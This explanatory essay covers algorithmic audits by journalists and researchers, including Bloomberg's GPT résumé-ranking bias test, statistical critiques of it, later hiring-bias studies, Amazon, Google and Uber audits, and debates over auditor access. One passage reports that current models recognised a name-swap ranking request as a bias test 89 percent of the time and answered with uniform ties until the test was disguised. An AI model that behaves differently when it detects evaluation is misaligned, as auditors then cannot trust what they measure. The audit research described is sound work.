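With eight groups, some will be lucky and others unlucky. On average the lowest count would be about 109 and the highest about 141, which gives

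109 ÷ 141 ≈ 0.77

By the same approximation, about two in three unbiased experiments of this size would fail the four-fifths rule, because the rule compares rates and does not account for how many picks they are based on. With 10,000 unbiased picks, the lowest and highest counts would be about 1,200 and 1,300, and their ratio would be 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold.

A significance test takes the number of picks into account. Because Bloomberg had published its data, Aline Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, could run one. Lerner used a chi-squared test, which adds up how far the eight counts are from 125:

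χ² = Σ (O − 125)² ÷ 125

Here O is the number of times a group came first. An unbiased sorter would produce a total above 14.07 only 5 percent of the time. Lerner's p-values were:

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

Two of the eight results are far too uneven to be chance, and both come from GPT-3.5. The other six have p-values above the usual 5 percent threshold. Lerner's article says near the start that there was "no evidence of racial bias", but its own table contradicts this. It also gives two p-values for GPT-4 on software engineers, 0.2442 in the text and 0.1658 in the table. Both are above the threshold, but the article does not explain the difference.

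The article also goes too far in labeling each significant result "racial bias", since the test only measures whether the eight groups came first equally often. For the HR role, gender may explain much of the unevenness. Lerner runs interviewing.io, which sells interview practice and introduces its best performers to employers, so its business stands to benefit from an article arguing that AI is bad at judging résumés. Lerner asked Bloomberg for its data and an explanation before publishing, and the article reports no reply.

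A result above the threshold does not show that GPT treated the groups equally. With 1,000 rankings, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting bias against a single group only if that group's share of first places falls from 12.5 percent to about 8.5 percent, by a standard power calculation. Lerner concedes in a footnote that a larger sample might reveal more. The test also counts only first places and ignores the order of the other seven in each ranking.

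One of Bloomberg's figures appears inconsistent with the table. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first for the software job 11 percent of the time, "36% less frequently than the best-performing group", which implies that the best group came first about 17 percent of the time. In 1,000 picks, a gap that large would give a p-value below 0.05 however the other six groups divided the rest, but Lerner's p-values for that job are 0.47 and 0.17. Bloomberg may have calculated the 36 percent relative to the Black women's share instead of the best group's. The best group would then have had about 15 percent, and counts like those would fit the GPT-3.5 result in the table.

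Lerner also writes that Bloomberg reported bias in every combination of job and model except retail managers ranked by GPT-4. If so, Bloomberg reported bias in five of the six results that chance can explain. A rule that flags two-thirds of unbiased experiments would flag four of those six on average. The claim about GPT-3.5 therefore holds for two jobs, but the broader claim, including the part about GPT-4, lacks enough support. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

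### Later tests disagree about GPT-3.5

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), inspired by Yin and Alba's investigation, also tested GPT-3.5 in *The Silicon Ceiling*. They submitted one résumé at a time for ten occupations, under 32 names, and asked for scores from 1 to 100 rather than a ranking. The differences were modest but statistically significant. Women scored lower in occupations where most workers are men, and people of colour scored lower than White people in mostly White fields. This supports Bloomberg's finding that the favoured group depends on the job.

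Gaebler and colleagues found a different pattern when they used real applications. They used a public records request to obtain files on candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, selected 801, and changed the names and pronouns. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, rated the candidates from 1 to 5. Women generally scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates scored higher than White ones. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports the same pattern across 11 models in what appears to be a later version of the study, so the two should not count as separate confirmations.

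In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai summarise their 2025 paper, for which they had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. GPT-3.5 scored Black men 0.30 points below White men on a 100-point scale. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, even this small gap would lower a Black man's chance of advancing by 1.4 percentage points.

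Gao and colleagues followed the field experiments most closely. They asked each of 14 models to answer yes or no on whether to call a candidate back, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. GPT-3.5 recommended calling back candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than Kline, Rose and Walters found among employers. It also favoured men.

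| Test of GPT-3.5 | Task | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Rank eight résumés | Depended on the job |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score one résumé from 1 to 100 | Groups already common in the occupation |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a teaching candidate from 1 to 5 | Women and racial minorities |
| An and colleagues | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | Women; Black men did worst |
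| Gao and colleagues | Call back, yes or no | White people and men |

These teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated several times. Even so, the results in the table seem to depend heavily on the job, the candidates and the question, which is a reason not to treat any one of them as a general fact about the model.

### Newer models

Gao and colleagues tested 13 models released from 2024 on. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations, perhaps because developers changed how they train models after the initial training on text. But GPT-3.5 is their only model from before 2024, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that it favoured minorities.

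The result also conflicts with that of An and colleagues, who tested five models, four of them from 2024. Part of the conflict may arise because Gao and colleagues report one racial gap for men and women together. In An and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5, Black men score 0.30 points below White men, but Black women score 0.16 above White women. Averaging the two gaps would hide most of the penalty for Black men. Averaging would not explain why so many of the newer models favoured Black names overall.

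Other tasks can produce different results. Researchers at the University of Washington (2024) tested three open-source models with 120 first names and more than 500 job listings. The models ranked résumés by how closely their text matched the job description, as a search engine might. White-associated names ranked higher than Black-associated ones in 85 percent of the tests, according to *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025). These models also date from around 2024, so the lack of a pro-White gap in yes-or-no decisions does not extend to every hiring tool.

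The most recent evidence mostly shows small or undetectable effects. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which included caste surnames in a study of hiring in India, found little or no average bias when models matched candidates to a clear job description. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested hiring, lending and medical triage, using ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction.

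The order of the candidates had an effect at least comparable to that of race. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest difference in rank between racial groups, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that order matters more than race. Bloomberg had shuffled the candidates, which guarded against this effect.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that Yin's type of test may no longer work on current models. When they submitted the same application under four names and allowed ties, the models ranked all four equally every time. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. When the researchers asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. To get a usable ranking, the researchers had to vary the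 quality of the applications and spread the names evenly across strong and weak ones. The ties then stopped, and only 2 percent of the models' unprompted answers identified the request as a bias test.

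## What the audits changed and what outside testing cannot show

Companies sometimes changed their systems while Yin and his partners were still reporting, as Google did with its advertising blocklist. Political effects are harder to trace to the audits because lawmakers and regulators were often already investigating the same companies.

### Google and Amazon before Congress

On 29 July 2020, the day after Jeffries and Yin published the Google audit, the House antitrust subcommittee questioned the heads of Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook. According to The Markup (2020), the chair, David Cicilline, told Google's Sundar Pichai that 63 percent of searches starting on Google also end on Google's own websites. But the audit's figure of 62.6 percent was Google's share of the area of the first screen, and the reporters had no data on where people went next. The Markup connected the remark to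 the audit's result but did not point out the mistake.

The subcommittee had opened its inquiry in 2019, before the audit, and this was its sixth hearing. Yin told In Old News that he didn't think the team had sent its findings to Cicilline's staff. The subcommittee's final report also mentioned The Markup's work, according to The Markup's *Lawmakers Propose Federal Legislation to Stop Google Preferencing Itself in Search Results* (2021). The bill described in that article would have banned self-preferencing, but Congress did not pass it.

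The Amazon audit had a more specific effect. Four days after it came out, five members of the House Judiciary Committee, from both parties, wrote to Amazon's chief executive that recent reporting contradicted sworn testimony by Amazon executives (House Judiciary Committee, 2021). One of those executives, Nate Sutton, had testified in 2019 that Amazon's algorithms predict what customers want to buy "regardless of the seller". The members cited Reuters first, then The Markup, then older reports by *The Wall Street Journal* and The Capitol Forum. In one of their five demands, which concerned only the audit, they asked Amazon to respond to it and explain why the company did not label its brands' listings as advertisements.

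In March 2022 the House Judiciary Committee (2022) asked the Justice Department to investigate Amazon for possible obstruction of Congress. Much of the committee's case concerned Amazon's use of sellers' data, which the audit had not examined. Asked about search, Amazon had said that it occasionally showed promotions for its own products, with labels such as "featured from our brands". Its lawyers denied that its algorithms put Amazon products first, but the company refused to hand over the records that might have proved them right.

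Those records might have shown whether Amazon reserved the top spot through a separate rule. If it did, Sutton's statement about the algorithms could have been literally true. The committee noted that a literally true statement can still be misleading enough to count as obstruction.

The Markup (2022) lists the letter, the referral and the House and Senate bills against self-preferencing as the impact of its Amazon series. The letter and the referral both cite the audit, so the link is clear. The House bill is a weaker example because lawmakers introduced it four months before the audit appeared.

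It is less certain that an audit changed how Amazon labels its own products. The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own “Brands” First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021) reported that Amazon disclosed its ownership on only 23 percent of the Amazon-owned products in the sample. The reporters also released a browser extension that outlined Amazon's brands in orange. About half a year later, according to Yin, Amazon began marking these products "Amazon brand" in its search results. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Stops Hiding Its Private Label Brands* calls the reason unclear and suggests that Amazon may have been responding to antitrust inquiries. The audit may have contributed, since the lawmakers had used it to ask about labelling, but Amazon did not give that as a reason. The label was also easy to miss, and some shoppers did not see it at all.

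### Uber and Lyft's driver lockouts

In 2024 Uber and Lyft began blocking New York drivers from their apps for hours at a time. The reason lay in the city's minimum-pay formula, which compensates drivers for waiting between trips:

minimum pay = base pay for the trip ÷ utilisation rate

The utilisation rate is the share of drivers' logged-in time that they spend carrying passengers. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains that the city applied a rate of 58 percent as long as the previous year's actual rate was at least 53 percent. If the actual rate was lower, the city used it instead, and pay went up. A trip with base pay of $20 would earn a driver $34.48 at 58 percent but $38.46 at 52 percent. The companies could keep the rate up and avoid the increase by logging out idle drivers.

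The ride-hailing companies said driver lockouts were rare, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*. Yin could not check this by scraping, because only the company and the driver can see a lockout. The Bloomberg team asked drivers for screenshots instead, as he describes in the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*. Natalie Lung and Evan Gorelick had found drivers sharing them on WhatsApp, so Yin built a chatbot there to collect them, drawing on an open-source one by the MIT researcher Dana Calacci. Aaron Gordon, who had collected drivers' receipts for an earlier investigation at Jalopnik, led six reporters in checking every image.

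In three weeks, nearly 900 drivers sent more than 7,300 screenshots, which showed lockouts at almost every hour of the day. Uber had locked drivers out 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access. The team also checked fares at 83 addresses every ten minutes and found more than 430 lockouts near areas with surge pricing, where demand exceeds the supply of drivers.

The drivers were volunteers, about 1 percent of those registered in the city. Their screenshots are good evidence that lockouts also happened outside quiet periods, but they cannot show what share of all drivers the companies had locked out at a given time. The team's estimate that each company withheld millions of dollars in wages depends on a model of how the city would have set pay without the lockouts. The reporters deleted the screenshots by the end of 2024, as they had promised, so nobody can now check their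 classifications against the originals.

Neither company denied the lockouts. Uber agreed that they were "horrible" but blamed the pay rule. Officials had begun to act before the data investigation appeared:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2024 | Bloomberg reports that Uber has begun lockouts |
| 15 July 2024 | The city's taxi commissioner says tighter rules are in preparation |
| 30 September 2024 | The city comptroller asks the commission for lockout data |
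| 10 October 2024 | Bloomberg publishes the data investigation |
| 17 October 2024 | The comptroller cites it in calling for an end to lockouts |
| January 2025 | The commission publishes proposed rules, and Uber and Lyft receive demands from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| 25 June 2025 | The commission passes the rules |

The July date comes from Bloomberg Law's *NYC Regulator to Clamp Down on Uber, Lyft Driver Lockouts* (2024), and the September one from the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (2024). The data investigation therefore cannot have prompted the city's first steps, although Bloomberg's earlier reporting may have. The commission does cite the investigation in a footnote, beside a 2019 Vice article, as evidence that the companies had restricted access. The new rules require a company to give 72 hours' notice before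 blocking a driver for the day. Once a driver has logged in, the company must normally allow access for 16 hours. Each violation carries a $500 fine.

The link to the FTC inquiry is weaker. CUNY's biography of Yin says the reporting led to it. But according to PYMNTS's *Uber and Lyft Face FTC Probe Over Alleged Collusion* (2025), which summarises Bloomberg's own coverage, the inquiry concerned the companies' July 2024 agreement with the city. The FTC wanted to know whether the agreement had let the two competitors coordinate on hiring and pay. Uber denied making any deal with Lyft. The FTC knew about the lockout investigation, because *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, 2024) cited it in a case about Lyft's misleading pay advertisements, but the citation does not show that the investigation prompted the later inquiry.

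### Influence on reporters and researchers

Other people's uses of Yin's published material are easy to document. Local newsrooms used the internet-price data in their reporting, Lerner re-analysed the GPT rankings, and Armstrong and colleagues designed an experiment inspired by the Bloomberg test. Jürgensmeier and Skiera used the Amazon audit as a starting point for criticism. According to Yin's biography on GIJN's site, the Los Angeles city council cited "Still Loading" when it acted to outlaw digital discrimination.

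It is harder to show that he changed how newsrooms work. In 2023 he told In Old News that *Consumer Reports* and *The Washington Post* were publishing longer methodologies, but that the practice was "still a rarity". He did not claim they had copied The Markup. ProPublica had already published its data and a detailed methodology with "Machine Bias" in 2016. Two of that investigation's reporters, Angwin and Surya Mattu, had therefore used the format before they worked with Yin at The Markup.

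Academic auditing is older still. Metaxa and colleagues trace it to social scientists' field experiments on discrimination. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) names Christian Sandvig and colleagues as early proponents of applying such experiments to algorithms. According to the review, journalists mostly uncover unknown risks and researchers then measure them. Yin's audits do both, which may be his most distinctive contribution. However, the review's two main examples of investigative reporting are studies of TikTok by *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg, neither of which is Yin's.

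Reporters now learn this kind of work from many people. *Cracking the Black Box* (Ilagan, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a set of training slides for an international journalism conference, draws on investigations by ProPublica, *The Wall Street Journal* and The Markup. It also covers a test of the ride-hailing company Grab in the Philippines. Twenty researchers tried to book rides on ten routes every hour from 6 a.m. to midnight for a week, and the team also collected data from an API. Across more than 8,000 entries, fares always included a surge fee. The design resembles Yin's work, but Ilagan, Geiger and colleagues do not say in the slides that it came from him.

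### What an outsider cannot see

An outside audit can show that a system treats people differently without showing why. A 2026 letter published by Senator Lee's office cites a *Consumer Reports* test in which riders requested the same trip at almost the same time. The median gap between their fares was roughly 50 percent. The companies might have used personal data to set those fares, but a random pricing experiment could also produce gaps. A paired-input test can narrow the possibilities, but it cannot reveal why a company uses a particular detail.

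Regulators can require companies to answer their questions. In October 2026, the FTC ordered Uber, Lyft and seven other companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices or pay, according to Smalley (2026) in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*. Companies with gig workers must disclose the "inputs, tools and procedures" involved.

The choice of queries can also mislead, as the trending searches in the Google audit show. Breaking results down by topic helps readers see how much the choice matters. Collecting real users' searches, as Farronato and colleagues did on Amazon, gets closer to what people see.

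Yin and Jeffries left out personalisation by running their searches without logging in. To study it, The Markup's Citizen Browser project paid a panel of more than a thousand Americans to install software that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. In January 2021 Yin and Alfred Ng used the panel to show that Facebook was still recommending political groups after promising to stop. Facebook later blamed technical problems. But a panel is expensive, and people who agree to install monitoring software may differ from those who refuse. Panel members also behave differently from one another online, so reporters cannot easily tell how much of the difference between two feeds comes from the algorithm.

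Bloomberg's GPT experiment had a different weakness, because a recruiting product may not behave like the unmodified model the reporters tested. In GIJN's *Tips for Investigating Algorithm Harm*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann suggests that reporters sign up for trial accounts to test the vendor's tool. Even then, an employer may configure the tool differently from the trial version.

A company can change its system the day after reporters test it. Reporters' only remedy is to keep records and repeat the test, which requires continued access. Amazon's API for identifying its own brands still worked more than a year after the audit, but Google altered the response that had exposed its blocklist.

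Companies can also close accounts or threaten legal action. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. American auditors worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Sandvig and other researchers challenged it in court, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that violating a website's terms of service was not in itself a crime under the law. The ruling did not stop companies from blocking scrapers or suing for breach of contract.

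### What internal access adds

Ilagan and colleagues distinguish "black box" tests, which reporters usually run on companies, from "glass box" investigations, which usually concern governments. Public-records laws make the second kind possible by letting reporters request the model file, code, input variables, descriptions of the training data and any internal evaluations.

Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained this kind of access to a system that Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. It published the results with *Wired* in 2023. The reporters had the model and training data on 12,707 people, so they could see all 315 variables and change one at a time to measure its effect on the risk score. Some variables recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements of recipients. An outsider without the model could not have known that the system used these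 judgements or how much they affected the score.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system and let Lighthouse and its partners examine the attempt. According to their 2025 investigation, the city found that its first model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often. The city reweighted the training data to correct this. In a live pilot, the model then wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. To find these errors, the city had to know which flagged applicants had done nothing wrong, and a model's inputs and outputs do not contain that information.

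Companies can study their own users in the same way. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI researchers took requests from real ChatGPT conversations, a sample Bloomberg could not have drawn, and compared the answers when only the user's name changed. A language model reviewed the differences, so the researchers could study private conversations without reading them all. They reported that fewer than 1 percent of the name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. But the study tested the names of ChatGPT users, not job candidates, so it does not answer Bloomberg's question. Outsiders also cannot check the conversations, and OpenAI decided what to measure and publish about its own product.

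Researchers with access to a model's weights can also try to repair it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran paired-input tests on commercial and open models. Adding realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percent, favouring Black candidates over White candidates and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably help.

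The researchers then looked inside the open models. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers, and they identified the patterns in those numbers that varied with race and gender. When they set these patterns to a neutral value as the model ran, the gaps fell below 2.5 percent. They could not do this to the commercial models, whose weights are secret, though their outside tests had found the gaps in both kinds of model.

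*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI auditors need more access because those who can only send queries cannot try every input and may miss rare failures. With the model's weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, examine parts of the model separately, or retrain it to see whether a hidden ability emerges. The paper also argues for access to documentation, training data and internal test results. To address companies' worries about leaks, it suggests that auditors could work through restricted software or on company premises.

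The argument is persuasive when the goal is to find faults in a model, but outside audits are still useful. An owner who grants access can choose the auditor, limit the questions or withdraw permission. Amazon would not show even Congress the records behind its denials. Yin and Jeffries didn't need Amazon's permission to record what its shoppers saw, and other people could check their work without it too.

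The European Union is trying to make access less dependent on the owner's consent. Its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. According to Panigutti and colleagues, these companies must undergo yearly independent audits and give the auditors meaningful access to their systems. Article 40 also gives independent researchers rights to data. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request non-public data if they are studying systemic risks in the EU.

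A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public, and companies have resisted it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made such data too hard to get. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Newsrooms benefit less from the law because applicants for non-public data must belong to a research organisation. A reporter at Bloomberg would usually need an academic partner, and the law would not have given access to Uber's records on drivers in New York.
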